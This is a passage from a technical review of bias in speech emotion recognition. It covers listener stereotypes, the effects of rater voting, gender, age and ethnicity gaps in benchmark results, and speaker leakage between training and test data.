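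There is even less evidence of racial bias in how listeners hear anger, although the bias is fairly well established for faces. NC State (2020) describes a study in which prospective teachers were 1.36 times more likely to show racialised anger bias against Black children than against white children when judging their facial expressions. For voices, *Sounding Black* found that listeners assigned more racial stereotypes to Black American speakers who sounded more stereotypically Black, but these stereotypes were traits rather than emotions.

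Weissler and Boland (2019), in *Sounding Like a Stereotype*, tested how listeners judge anger. A Black woman who spoke African American English and a white woman who spoke mainstream American English recorded the same 24 unemotional words, such as "pineapple", in happy, neutral and angry tones. One hundred people in the United States judged the speaker's race and mood from single words. The table gives their judgements of mood, with "neutral" calculated as the remainder.

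| Tone acted | Speaker | Heard as happy | Heard as neutral | Heard as angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | White | 93.5% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Happy | Black | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| Neutral | White | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Neutral | Black | 7% | 77% | 16% |
| Angry | White | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Angry | Black | 7% | 70% | 23% |

Weissler and Boland had predicted that the Black woman's neutral speech would sound angrier, but the difference was only 2 percentage points. With 400 judgements per cell, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, so the result does not rule out a modest stereotype effect. When both women acted anger, listeners heard it much less often from the Black woman. She may have acted more mildly, since listeners also missed more of her happiness.

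The null result is also weak because listeners often took both speakers to be white, and a stereotype about Black women is unlikely to affect someone who thinks the speaker is white. But listeners' judgements of race changed with tone. They were most likely to call the white woman white when she sounded happy, and the Black woman Black when she sounded neutral or angry. As in Korb's experiment, the effect of emotion on perceived group was clearer than the reverse effect.

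### Accent, clear speech and the listener's background

A foreign accent may make speech seem less emotional. In *War feels less horrid in a foreign accent*, Bazzi, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) played 192 Spanish words to 41 native speakers. Synthetic voices spoke the words in either a native accent or an Italian, British, Finnish or Romanian one, and across the experiment every word appeared in both native and foreign accents. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), unpleasant words averaged 2.65 in a native accent and 2.88 in a foreign one, a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Pleasant words also seemed less pleasant in a foreign accent. But listeners found the foreign accents harder to understand, which could explain the effect, and they rated their own feelings rather than the speaker's.

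Other results on accent are inconsistent. Hatzidaki, Baus and Costa (2015), in *The way you say it, the way I feel it*, found that Spanish listeners' brain responses to emotional words differed between native and foreign accents, but *Would you respect a norm if it sounds foreign?* notes that the listeners' behaviour did not. In *Does criticism in a foreign accent hurt less?*, 30 listeners rated speakers who criticised someone as less friendly when the speakers had a native accent than when they had a foreign one. *Criticism in a foreign accent does not hurt less* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. If raters hear foreign-accented speech as flatter, a system trained on their labels would tend to miss anger and joy in those speakers, whereas people usually worry about false alarms.

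People can also sound angry because they are trying to be understood. In *Perceived Anger in Clear and Conversational Speech*, listeners rated clear speech, the careful style people use with someone who is hard of hearing, as angry more often than ordinary conversation. The effect was stronger for talkers who were good at speaking clearly, and its pattern differed between younger and older listeners. These listeners are overgeneralising from a vocal cue, and a system trained on their labels could learn the same mistake.

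Listeners can judge emotion in languages they don't know. In *Processing emotional prosody in a foreign language*, German and Hebrew speakers reliably identified emotions from tone of voice in each other's language. In *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, two cultural groups each identified about 60% of emotions correctly, compared with 20% expected from guessing. But people often do better in their own language. *Speak or shout?* describes an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which English Canadian and Indian listeners heard nonsense sentences modelled on English and Hindi, and each group was more accurate in its native language. Raters who don't speak a corpus's language will therefore add errors to the labels that native raters would avoid.

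The listener's gender seems to matter little. Women in Lausen and Schacht's experiment identified 69% of emotions in words and 75% in sentences and cries, against 67% and 73% for men. Each difference was about 0.3 standard deviations, and neither was statistically significant in a simple comparison. Of the 14 earlier studies they list, nine found that women did better overall and five found no difference. *Perception of emotionally loaded vocal expressions*, which compared listeners in Estonia, Finland, Sweden, Russia and the United States, found that country and age affected accuracy but gender did not, though in Sweden men were better than women at recognising emotions in sentences.

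### What a majority vote does to a bias

Voting is supposed to cancel out individual mistakes, and it does cancel rare ones. Suppose five raters independently choose between "angry" and "neutral", and each has a probability p of choosing "angry". The probability that "angry" wins is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If the clips are clearly calm, each rater might have a 2% chance of choosing "angry" for a woman's clip and a 12% chance for a man's. After the vote, almost none of the women's clips and 1.4% of the men's are labelled "angry", so the bias nearly disappears. But if the clips are ambiguous and the chances are 45% for women and 55% for men, "angry" wins for 41% of women's clips and 59% of men's, and the difference grows from 10 points to almost 19.

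Ambiguous clips are common. In *Tutorial on Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Emotion Recognition Systems*, Chien and Lee report a Fleiss' kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 for each emotion in both IEMOCAP and BIIC-Podcast, a podcast corpus. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between raters, with 0 being the agreement expected by chance and 1 perfect agreement. One of their BIIC-Podcast examples is labelled "angry" because two of its four raters chose anger, while the others chose contempt and sadness.

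A soft label avoids this distortion because it records each emotion's share of the raters' votes. In both examples above, the share for "angry" would differ by 10 points on average between men and women. Soft labels don't remove the bias, so a system trained on them can still learn the raters' stereotype, but at closer to its true size than with majority labels.

Soft labels also leave out who cast each vote. In an illustration from the tutorial, three women hear a clip as happy and two men hear it as neutral. The vote shares don't show that the raters split by gender, so developers need the individual ratings and some information about the raters. They also need to know the order of the clips, since an earlier clip can influence a rater's next judgement.

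### Men's and women's ratings in IEMOCAP

Chien and Lee (2023), in *Achieving Fair Speech Emotion Recognition via Perceptual Fairness*, looked for differences between male and female raters in IEMOCAP. For 7,362 clips, each labelled with one of five emotions, they worked out which emotion the male raters had agreed on and which the female raters had. They then compared each group's choice with the official label, which comes from a vote of all the raters.

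| Official label | Clips | Men's choice matches | Women's choice matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,706 | 90% | 35% |
| Happiness | 1,633 | 92% | 81% |
| Anger | 1,099 | 91% | 51% |
| Sadness | 1,080 | 86% | 54% |
| Frustration | 1,844 | 29% | 76% |
| All | 7,362 | 81% | 60% |

The men and women disagreed about 4,324 clips, or 59% of the total. On those clips, the official label matched the men's judgement about twice as often as the women's.

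These differences are far too large to be good evidence of how men and women in general hear emotion. IEMOCAP has only six raters, two men and four women, and as few as three of them judged a given clip. One man's habit of choosing "anger" over "frustration" could produce much of the pattern. Lausen and Schacht, with 290 listeners, found gaps of about 2 points. They measured accuracy against the acted emotion, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but IEMOCAP's labels seem more likely to reflect the habits of six people than a deep difference between the sexes.

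Chien and Lee's remedy has two stages. In stage one, a network learns a representation of each clip that is useful for predicting emotion but carries little information about the gender of the raters. The quantity it minimises is

L<sub>Rep</sub> = L<sub>1</sub> − L<sub>A</sub> + αL<sub>D</sub>

L<sub>1</sub> is the error in predicting the official emotion label. L<sub>A</sub> is the error of a second classifier that predicts rater gender from the representation of the disputed clips. The formula subtracts this error, so the network is trained to make the second classifier fail. L<sub>D</sub> is the Wasserstein distance between the representations for the two rater groups, roughly the amount of work needed to turn one distribution into the other, and α is the weight given to L<sub>D</sub>.

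In the second stage, another network learns to predict either the men's or the women's label from this representation. A triplet loss pulls together examples with the same rater gender and pushes apart examples with different rater genders. The user can choose a male, female or gender-free reading of the same clip.

The next table compares stage one with an ordinary network. The parity score measures how far predictions on disputed clips favour one rater group's perception, and 0 is ideal. The F1 scores cover the clips on which men and women agreed.

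| Emotion | Parity score, ordinary | Parity score, stage one | F1, ordinary | F1, stage one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.650 | 0.350 | 79.1 | 77.1 |
| Happiness | 0.428 | 0.126 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| Anger | 0.389 | 0.189 | 80.5 | 78.7 |
| Sadness | 0.169 | 0.088 | 88.5 | 80.0 |
| Frustration | 0.626 | 0.448 | 67.6 | 66.8 |

Chien and Lee describe the loss of accuracy as slight, but they leave out sadness, for which F1 fell by 8.5 points. Over all clips, F1 for neutral speech fell from 77.7 to 68.8. For comparison, they also ran an existing method for fair representations. Its parity scores were within 0.02 of theirs for every emotion, so most of the improvement does not depend on their design.

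Stage two predicted each group's labels much better than an ordinary network did. F1 rose from 66.5 to 88.3 for the women's anger labels and from 62.2 to 85.2 for the men's frustration labels. The tests used recording sessions not used in training, but the same raters could appear in both. The network may have learnt the preferences of these two men and four women, and the results do not show that it would predict anyone else's. It is therefore premature to offer the output to users as a "male" or "female" perspective.

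Raters can differ from one another without being biased against any group of speakers. If a rater hears frustration in everyone, women and men alike, the labels will be odd but will not favour either group. Bias against speakers arises when a rater's judgement depends on who is speaking, or when different raters judge different groups. Chien and Lee don't break down the ratings by the speaker's gender, and they name the combination of speaker and rater bias as their next topic.

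### From the listener to the model

Listener experiments can show how a stereotype could enter the labels, but not whether a trained model has learnt it. A listener may hear anger in a voice because of beliefs about the speaker's group. Because a network is trained on just the sound and the labels, it can reproduce this bias only if the biased labels correlate with something audible, such as pitch or accent. The experiments also use half-second vowels and single words, which are very different from the podcasts and dialogues that developers train models on.

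A speech emotion model may be biased because the raters who labelled its training clips were biased, or because it overgeneralised from too few speakers. To find out which, a researcher could train the same network twice on the same clips, using labels from different raters each time, and compare its errors for each group of speakers. If the stereotyped errors appeared with only one set of labels, the labels would be responsible.

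### Felt, intended and perceived emotion

Accuracy in SER measures agreement with raters. "The speaker's emotion" can mean three different things, so it goes too far to call accuracy meaningless because the raters may be wrong, or to claim that they cannot be wrong because the system should predict exactly what they hear.

A nervous job applicant may try to sound enthusiastic but strike the interviewer as irritated. The felt emotion is anxiety, the intended emotion is enthusiasm and the perceived emotion is irritation. A system that outputs "irritated" is right only about the perceived emotion. Even when actors in a studio try to convey one clear emotion, listeners often miss it. They did so in more than a quarter of cases in Lausen and Schacht's experiment, which did not measure what the actors felt.

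Perceived emotion is a sensible target for some uses. An actor practising a speech, or a company testing whether its recorded announcements sound friendly, wants to know how listeners will react. If those listeners tend to hear a certain voice as angry, a system that predicts this is useful, even when the listeners are prejudiced. Accuracy then measures how well the system predicts the audience's reaction, provided the raters resemble that audience. The Texas students who supplied most of MSP-Podcast's labels may not resemble the audience for a Spanish-accented helpline. People who share a speaker's dialect may also judge it differently from people who don't, which researchers have examined with tweets in African American English.

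Listeners' labels record perceived emotion, so a system that predicts them well may still be wrong about what the speaker feels. If a call centre uses the system's output to discipline an employee for sounding angry to customers, perceived anger is at least relevant, though the customers' prejudice may be why the employee sounds angry to them. If a clinic uses the same output to decide whether a patient is distressed, it needs to know what the patient feels, and a high score against raters' labels is no evidence that the system can detect that. A benchmark should therefore state whether it measures perceived or felt emotion and who its raters were. An F1 of 80% for "anger as these six people heard it" is meaningful, and becomes misleading only when a developer shortens the description to "anger".

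## Benchmark results broken down by gender, age and ethnicity

Researchers can look for bias in an existing system by comparing its scores on clips of women and clips of men. This takes little work, since it needs only a labelled corpus that gives each speaker's group. But the scores are measured against the raters' labels, including any mistakes in them. Most published breakdowns are by gender, because few corpora give age or ethnicity.

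### Ninety-six systems compared by gender

The 2024 study *Emo-bias* is still notable for its size. Lin and colleagues took 15 self-supervised speech models and one classical feature set, FBank, which records the energy in each frequency band for each slice of sound. They put the same small classifier on top of each and trained it separately on each of six corpora, which made 96 systems. CREMA-D, IEMOCAP and MSP-IMPROV contain acted English, and NNIME contains acted Mandarin. The other two are podcast corpora, MSP-Podcast in English and BIIC-Podcast in Mandarin.

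For each emotion e, the gap is the F1 score for women minus the F1 score for men:

d<sub>e</sub> = F1<sub>e,female</sub> − F1<sub>e,male</sub>

To summarise a whole corpus, the team ignored the signs and averaged over its set of emotions E:

d<sub>c</sub> = (1/|E|) Σ<sub>e∈E</sub> |d<sub>e</sub>|

Most systems had slightly higher macro-F1 scores for women. The difference averaged 2.5 points on CREMA-D and 1.7 on IEMOCAP across nine of the best models, and was close to zero on MSP-Podcast. The gaps for single emotions were much larger. The Mandarin gaps mentioned earlier came from BIIC-Podcast and were about 29 points in women's favour for happy speech and 25 in men's favour for neutral speech. MSP-Podcast has the same eight emotions, but its gaps for happy and neutral speech were only about 2 and 3 points. Its largest gap was for anger, about 9 points in women's favour.

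d<sub>c</sub> varied more between corpora than between self-supervised models. Averaged over the six corpora, it ranged from 4.9 to 6.3 points across the models. By corpus, the models' scores ranged from 2.7–4.2 points on IEMOCAP to 8.4–11.3 on BIIC-Podcast. Lin and colleagues identify Modified CPC and XLS-R as the most biased models, but their averages are less than two points higher than the others'.

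A small gap can also mean that a system performs poorly for everyone. FBank had the lowest average d<sub>c</sub>, at 2.7 points, which the team attributes to its poor accuracy. On BIIC-Podcast, all nine models reported in detail had a gap of exactly 0.0 for disgust, which counts as perfect fairness in the average but most likely arose because none of them recognised any disgust in either sex.

A third formula tests whether systems do better on women's pleasant emotions and men's unpleasant ones:

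d<sub>v</sub> = Σ<sub>pleasant</sub> d<sub>e</sub> − Σ<sub>unpleasant</sub> d<sub>e</sub> + (p<sub>+</sub>d<sub>s,+</sub> − p<sub>−</sub>d<sub>s,−</sub>)

The last term covers surprise (s), which can be pleasant or unpleasant. p<sub>+</sub> and p<sub>−</sub> are the shares of pleasant and unpleasant speech, and d<sub>s,+</sub> and d<sub>s,−</sub> are the gaps for pleasant and unpleasant surprise. Systems trained on the two Mandarin corpora had clearly positive scores, while those trained on the English corpora had a mix of positive and negative scores. Mandarin itself may not be the reason, because there are only two Mandarin corpora and d<sub>v</sub> is a sum, so it tends to be larger for a corpus with many emotions. NNIME has eleven emotions and MSP-IMPROV has four.

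### The mix of emotions in the training data

Lin and colleagues suspected that the gaps came from differences in how often women and men express each emotion in the training data. They averaged the soft labels for each gender and subtracted the men's averages from the women's. In their illustration, women's clips average 0.2 neutral, 0.3 anger, 0.4 sadness and 0.1 happiness, and men's average 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, so the differences are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and −0.2. For each system, the team calculated the correlation between these differences and the gaps in F1.

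The table summarises the 16 systems for each corpus. Its last column gives the correlation needed for statistical significance at the 5% level. This threshold depends on the number of emotions.

| Corpus | Speech | Emotions | Average correlation | Range | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-IMPROV | Acted | 4 | 0.82 | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.95 |
| CREMA-D | Acted | 6 | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.96 | 0.81 |
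| IEMOCAP | Acted | 9 | 0.68 | 0.41 to 0.94 | 0.67 |
| NNIME | Acted | 11 | 0.58 | 0.35 to 0.73 | 0.60 |
| BIIC-Podcast | Natural | 8 | 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.62 | 0.71 |
| MSP-Podcast | Natural | 8 | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.48 | 0.71 |

The correlations are strong for acted speech and moderate for podcasts, where none of the 32 systems has a statistically significant correlation. All 96 correlations are positive, which gives the hypothesis some support. However, the 16 systems for each corpus share the same clips, so one unusual emotion in the data could shift all 16 correlations in the same direction.

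A more serious problem with using F1 here is that it depends on the base rate in the test set, even if the system treats both groups identically. In the earlier example, the classifier catches 80% of angry clips and wrongly flags 10% of the others in both groups. If 30% of women's clips and 10% of men's are angry, its F1 score is 79% for women and 59% for men. So a corpus in which more of the women's clips are angry would show an F1 gap in women's favour whether or not the system had learnt anything about gender. For corpora with cross-validation, the team calculated the emotion mix over the whole data set, including test clips, so some of the correlation probably comes from how F1 is calculated. Repeating the analysis with recall and false-positive rates would show how much.

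The "emotion mix" also depends partly on labelling. The emotions performed in CREMA-D are close to evenly balanced, so the women did not act happy much more often than the men. Any difference between them in the soft labels must come largely from how the actors performed or how the raters heard them.

### How a base rate becomes a bias

Even so, there is a good theoretical reason to expect the emotion mix to matter. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a clip is happy rather than neutral are

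P(happy | x, g) / P(neutral | x, g) = [P(x | happy, g) / P(x | neutral, g)] × [P(happy | g) / P(neutral | g)]

Here x is the sound and g is the speaker's gender. The first ratio on the right is the evidence from the clip, and the second is the base rate. Suppose the training data has three happy clips for every neutral one among women, and equal numbers among men. If a clip is ambiguous, the evidence ratio is 1, and the base rate alone determines the odds. The odds of happy to neutral are then 3 to 1 for a woman (a probability of 75%) and 1 to 1 for a man (50%), so the speaker's gender changes the result even when the clips are equally ambiguous.

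Training rewards a neural network for outputs that approximate this formula, even though the network doesn't calculate it. Pitch alone often reveals the speaker's gender. Suppose the system reduces each clip to a cheerfulness score. For both women and men, neutral clips average 0 and happy clips average 2, with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate rule for the training data would then give the following results on the whole test set.

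| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Happy to neutral clips in training | 3:1 | 1:1 |
| Score needed for "happy" | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Happy clips recognised | 94% | 84% |
| Neutral clips recognised | 67% | 84% |
| Neutral clips labelled happy | 33% | 16% |

The system's lower threshold for labelling women's speech as happy makes it more accurate as long as the women it is used on are happy three times as often as they are neutral. But if a company installed it on a helpline where women are no more cheerful than men, it would mistake a woman's neutral remark for happiness twice as often as a man's. This is emotional overgeneralisation caused by a base rate rather than by tone of voice.

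This error may not show up in F1. If the test set had equal numbers of happy and neutral clips for each gender, recall for happiness would be 10 points higher for women, but F1 would be about 1 point lower because the extra false alarms reduce precision. Studies that report recall may therefore find larger gaps than *Emo-bias* did. *CO-VADA* (2025), which tests a debiasing method, reports that an ordinarily trained system has gender gaps in recall ranging from 24 points for sadness to 38 for happiness.

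As the calculation predicts, women are ahead on happy speech and behind on neutral in the BIIC-Podcast results. But the average correlation of 0.44 means that the emotion mix accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in that corpus's gaps. Lin and colleagues didn't test whether changing the mix would change the gaps, though they found that the gaps had little to do with gender associations in the pre-trained models. In the survey of speech fairness introduced earlier, Lin and colleagues advise researchers to examine the gender balance within each emotion first, then change it deliberately.

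### Tests by sex and pitch

Pitch may explain a gender gap if a system misclassifies naturally high voices as agitated. Derington and colleagues tested for both gender and pitch gaps in eleven models fine-tuned on MSP-Podcast.

The pitch test used podcast speakers with at least 25 clips and averaged each speaker's pitch, excluding clips below 50 or above 350 hertz as likely measurement errors. It then sorted the speakers into low (up to 145 hertz), medium (145 to 190) and high (above 190) groups. The low group is probably mostly men and the high group mostly women, so only the medium group is much use for separating the effects of pitch and sex. The test set has just 60 identified speakers in total.

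The sex test used both MSP-Podcast and IEMOCAP. The tests compare each group with the whole test set, using these limits:

| Measure | Limit for sex | Limit for pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Precision for each emotion | 7.5 points | 10 points |
| Recall for each emotion | 17.5 points | 22.5 points |
| Average recall over emotions | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| CCC for arousal, valence and dominance | 0.075 | 0.1 |

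The limits are looser than they look because they compare each group with the whole set. If women and men contribute equal numbers of angry clips, the overall recall for anger is the average of theirs. A system that recognised 80% of women's angry clips and 46% of men's would have an overall recall of 63%. Each sex would be 17 points from that figure, so the system would pass despite a 34-point gap between them.

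Every model passed at least 88% of the fairness tests for each task, and none completely failed any one kind of fairness test. These pass rates also include tests of accent, language and the sentiment of the words, and Derington and colleagues don't discuss sex or pitch separately. They report slight language biases in most models but mention none for sex. The results make a very large gender gap in these models unlikely, but provide little evidence about gaps of 10 or 20 points in recall, which would matter to users.

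### Accuracy gaps in Qwen2-Audio

Audio language models have had less scrutiny. D'Asaro and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio without extra training, giving it a clip and a written list of permitted emotions. If the reply didn't match a label exactly, their program chose the label with the most similar spelling. They ran each test ten times and averaged the results. All gaps in the table are in percentage points.

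| Attribute | Corpus | Parity gap | Recall gap | Reported accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | CREMA-D | 3.1 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Gender | IEMOCAP | 9.8 | 9.9 | 14.5 |
| Gender | EmoV-DB | 4.9 | 7.4 | 37.0 |
| Gender | RAVDESS | 2.3 | 12.4 | 46.6 |
| Gender | MELD | 4.9 | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Age | CREMA-D | 1.9 | 5.0 | 15.6 |
| Ethnicity | CREMA-D | 2.0 | 6.5 | 8.2 |

The parity gaps are low, so the model assigns emotion labels to women and men at fairly similar rates. The accuracy gaps for RAVDESS and EmoV-DB are surprisingly large. Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 on RAVDESS was 67%, so a gap of 47 points would mean that it classified roughly 90% of one sex's clips correctly and 44% of the other's.

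The reported recall gap of 12.4 points between the sexes could be an accident of small samples. RAVDESS has 1,440 spoken clips from 24 actors (Dair, Donovan and O'Reilly, 2021, *Linguistic and Gender Variation in Speech Emotion Recognition using Spectral Features*), and D'Asaro and colleagues divided it into folds and averaged the results. If a fold contains two women and two men, as the RAVDESS test set of Derington and colleagues does, each sex has only 16 clips for most emotions. Even if the model's true recall was 67% for everyone, the measured recall would then differ between the sexes by about 13 points on average. The gaps are absolute values, so averaging over folds doesn't cancel them, and a perfectly fair model might get a gap about as large as the reported one. Repeating each test ten times doesn't help, since the actors are the same each time.

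Accuracy is more stable because it uses all 120 clips per sex in the fold. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 5 points between the sexes. If some actors are also easier to recognise than others, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average gap rises to about 9 points. Small folds therefore inflate the accuracy gap, but they can't plausibly explain a gap of 47 points.

For EmoV-DB, the paper reports four speakers in its text but seven in its table. If there were two women and two men with similar numbers of clips, accuracy for one speaker would have to be 74 points lower than for the others to create a 37-point gap between the women and the men, which is possible but unlikely.

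The better explanation is the formula, because the team's accuracy measure may add up precision over all the emotions. In that case, the net difference per emotion would be only 5.8 points on RAVDESS, which has eight emotions, and 7.4 on EmoV-DB, which has five.

A second study supports this reading. In *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) labelled each speaker's gender by hand in 960 English clips derived from MELD, then tested the same version of Qwen2-Audio on them. They found a recall gap of 7.7 points, not far from the 9.9 that D'Asaro and colleagues report for MELD, but an accuracy gap of 1.75 points, compared with D'Asaro and colleagues' 19.3. The two teams used different selections of clips, but that is unlikely to explain why the accuracy gaps differ elevenfold when the recall gaps differ so little. Until someone recalculates them, the figures of 46.6 and 37.0 should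 not be cited as evidence that Qwen2-Audio is far less accurate for one sex.

Pang and colleagues also tested other audio language models in English, German and Japanese. With the three languages combined, the recall gap was between 9 and 10 points for Qwen2-Audio, Voxtral-Mini, Kimi-Audio and GPT-4o mini Audio. Ultravox's gap was only 2.8 points, but it classified only 25% of the clips correctly. Adding a transcript to the audio narrowed the average gender gap for three of the models and widened it for GPT-4o mini Audio and Ultravox. Ultravox's average gap rose from 1.9 to 4.9 points, while its accuracy rose from 25% to 31%.

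But gaps can also shrink as accuracy rises, as Di Felice (2024) found in a master's thesis on Italian speech, *Computational Biases of Foundation Models for Speech Emotion Recognition*. A ResNet, a type of image-recognition network applied here to pictures of sound, classified 34% of the clips correctly, and its recall for the seven emotions differed between women and men by an average of 12 points. WavLM classified 90% correctly, and its average gap was 6 points, though its recall for anger was still 13 points higher for women. Both patterns are possible because a system that gives everyone the same answer has no gap, and neither does one that is always right. Gaps are most likely between these extremes, so researchers should compare systems of similar accuracy.

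### Age and ethnicity

Di Felice's thesis is one of the few studies to look at age. Its main corpus, Emozionalmente, contains 6,902 clips from 431 Italian volunteers with an average age of 31. Di Felice divided them into younger and older speakers at age 27, then 30, then 40. With a simple classifier, recall differed between the age groups by an average of 4 to 7 points, compared with 14 points between women and men.

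These results are weak evidence that age matters little. The classifier was right only a third of the time, and a division at 27 puts people of 28 in the same group as people of 70. A division at 40 is more sensible, but it left only 16% of the cases in the older group. The breakdown can't show how well a system would recognise emotion in the speech of people in a care home.

The table above shows small ethnicity gaps for Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, at 2.0 points for parity and 6.5 for recall. The parity figure is an average over six emotions. With only two groups, it could result from the model moving almost 6% of one group's clips from "neutral" to "anger". With more groups, the average over pairs could hide a larger shift in one of them. D'Asaro and colleagues had to calculate the gap for each emotion before averaging, but they report neither those gaps nor which group fared worse, so readers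 can't tell whether the model labels Black speakers as angry too often.

Ogunnubi and colleagues analysed the emotions separately in the same corpus and found more error on anger for non-Caucasian speakers, but their measure combines false alarms with missed anger. Both studies of ethnicity use the same 91 actors speaking 12 sentences, so they can't confirm each other as studies of different people could.

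### Why the groups may differ

A gap between groups in a benchmark can come from the model, the labels, the recordings or the speakers, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Comparing models on the same data can partly separate these causes. In *Emo-bias*, very different pre-trained networks had similar gaps on the same corpus, so the choice of network was not the main cause. However, the networks could all have learnt the same shortcut from the training data.

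Recording quality is easy to overlook. Dair and colleagues found that the average amplitude of RAVDESS was about a ninth of EmoDB's. A classifier they trained on a loudness-dependent feature had an F1 score of 0.44 on RAVDESS and 0.66 on EmoDB, and they attribute the lower score to the quieter recordings. The same problem could arise between groups within a corpus. The Emozionalmente volunteers recorded themselves wherever they liked, with whatever equipment they had. If the older volunteers had worse microphones, a gap between age groups might have nothing to do with their voices. Researchers can check this by comparing loudness and background noise across groups, or by having everyone use the same equipment.

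Groups of speakers may also express emotions differently. The systems trained on MSP-Podcast scored about 9 F1 points higher on women's anger than on men's. In Lausen and Schacht's experiment, human listeners also recognised women's anger more often in the larger sets of actors. The languages and measures differ, so the match could be a coincidence. But if human listeners also find one group's anger harder to recognise, the cause may be how those speakers express it, and a new network won't necessarily close the gap.

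Errors in the labels are the hardest to rule out, because everything else is measured against the labels. For acted speech, researchers can compare the raters' answers with the emotion the actor was asked to perform. For natural speech, they can choose raters who know the speakers' way of talking. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) takes this approach with tweets, and where a tweet has more features of African American Vernacular English, it uses labels only from African American annotators fluent in the dialect. All the speech studies described above used the labels that came with their corpora, so none of them could detect a stereotype shared by the raters and the system.

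## Tests on speakers, recordings and languages absent from training

Developers can use a test score to predict how well a system will work for new users only if the test speakers were absent from training. Many researchers shuffle a corpus clip by clip, so the same voices end up in both the training and the test data. The score then partly reflects how closely the system has fitted those speakers' voices.

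### How a network learns the speaker

Suppose a corpus contains one woman, whose voice averages 210 hertz when calm and 280 when angry, and one man, whose voice averages 120 when calm and 190 when angry. Anger raises both voices by 70 hertz, but a single clip doesn't show the speaker's usual pitch, so a network can fit the corpus by memorising that 120 and 210 mean calm while 190 and 280 mean angry. It will classify other clips of these two people correctly, but it will mistake a new woman's calm voice for an angry one if it averages 190 hertz, and a new man's angry voice for a calm one if it averages 210.

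This shortcut combines who is speaking with how that person expresses anger. Identity alone is almost no help in a corpus such as RAVDESS, where every actor performs every emotion. It is much more useful when the label describes the speaker, as in depression detection from speech. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) reports accuracy of only 62% to 67% when a model's features carried almost no information about identity, and much higher scores only when the features preserved identity. Natural emotional speech probably lies between these cases, since a network can learn to link a podcast host's voice with anger if that host is usually angry.

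Splitting a corpus at random hides a network's weakness on new speakers. Each of the 24 RAVDESS actors contributes 60 clips, so a random 80% training set includes about 48 clips of every actor in the test set. In leave-one-speaker-out testing, the researcher trains on everyone except one speaker, tests on that speaker, and repeats this for each person in the corpus.

Even when one actor is held out for testing, that actor's voice can leak into the training data. IEMOCAP's ten actors performed in pairs, and *EMO-SUPERB* (2024) points out that clips of one speaker often include the other's voice. Holding out a whole session, with both its actors, is therefore safer. *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems* (2023) describes both methods as common but finds many recent studies that use neither. According to *EMO-SUPERB*, half of earlier IEMOCAP studies used random splits.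 This is less of a problem with MSP-Podcast, whose official split keeps speakers apart, as Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025) note in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*.

### The same models with familiar and unfamiliar speakers

Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *Beyond Accuracy*. They rebuilt seven published models and trained each one twice per corpus, once with a random split and once with the test speakers held out. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models, with the random-split result first. SAVEE is a small acted corpus with four speakers.

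| Model | Altered copies of clips | RAVDESS | EMO-DB | SAVEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with a small classifier | No | 84.7 → 70.8 | 96.8 → 89.9 | 84.4 → 58.8 |
| Recurrent network with attention | No | 74.2 → 52.1 | 79.0 → 60.0 | 64.4 → 33.0 |
| Vision transformer | No | 52.4 → 38.5 | 61.7 → 53.4 | 54.9 → 33.1 |
| EmoFormer | Yes | 91.5 → 55.2 | 93.4 → 64.2 | 89.1 → 29.6 |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 84.7 → 36.9 | 92.5 → 54.9 | 88.1 → 25.0 |

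Baah-Mensah and Owusu go too far in attributing these drops to memorised speakers and concluding that most published performance on acted corpora comes from recognising speakers rather than emotions. EmoFormer and the convolutional network were originally tested on data that had been enlarged before splitting with pitch-shifted, stretched or noisy copies of clips, so the test set contained altered copies of training clips. The random-split runs repeated this practice and the runs with new speakers did not, so the drops for these models reflect both the shared speakers and the altered copies. The models without altered copies lost 7 to 31 points, and those with them lost 29 to 63. The smaller range is the better estimate of how far performance falls on new speakers.

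A fourth corpus, EARS, supports this reading. It has 749 clips from 107 speakers, one per speaker for each of seven emotions, so a random split can't put another angry clip of the same person in the training data. Yet EmoFormer fell from 80% to 50% when Baah-Mensah and Owusu held out speakers. Altered copies of the test clips in the training data are a more likely explanation for the drop than memorised voices.

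The small number of training speakers also contributes to the losses on SAVEE. After one speaker is set aside for testing and another for deciding when to stop training, only two remain, compared with 19 on RAVDESS. Among the models that performed well to begin with, the wav2vec 2.0 model lost the least, perhaps because it had already been trained on 960 hours of other people's speech, but it was the only self-supervised model in the audit.

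Even when the test speakers are absent from training, a network can still exploit sentences that appear in both sets. Atmaja and Sasou (2022), in *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition*, used a Japanese corpus in which 100 people read the same 200 sentences, 50 for each of four emotions. With equal amounts of training data, a network scored 89% on a random split, 87% on new speakers and 62% on new sentences. Each sentence belongs to a single emotion, so a network can identify the emotion by recognising the sounds of the sentence.

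Oddly, the score was higher, at 71%, when both the speakers and the sentences were new. A test of 400 clips with all 100 speakers covers just four sentences, while the test with new speakers and new sentences covers about twenty of each. Four unusually hard sentences could therefore account for the difference. The small loss on new speakers is also uncertain, because that test covers only two people.

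### How much accuracy varies from person to person

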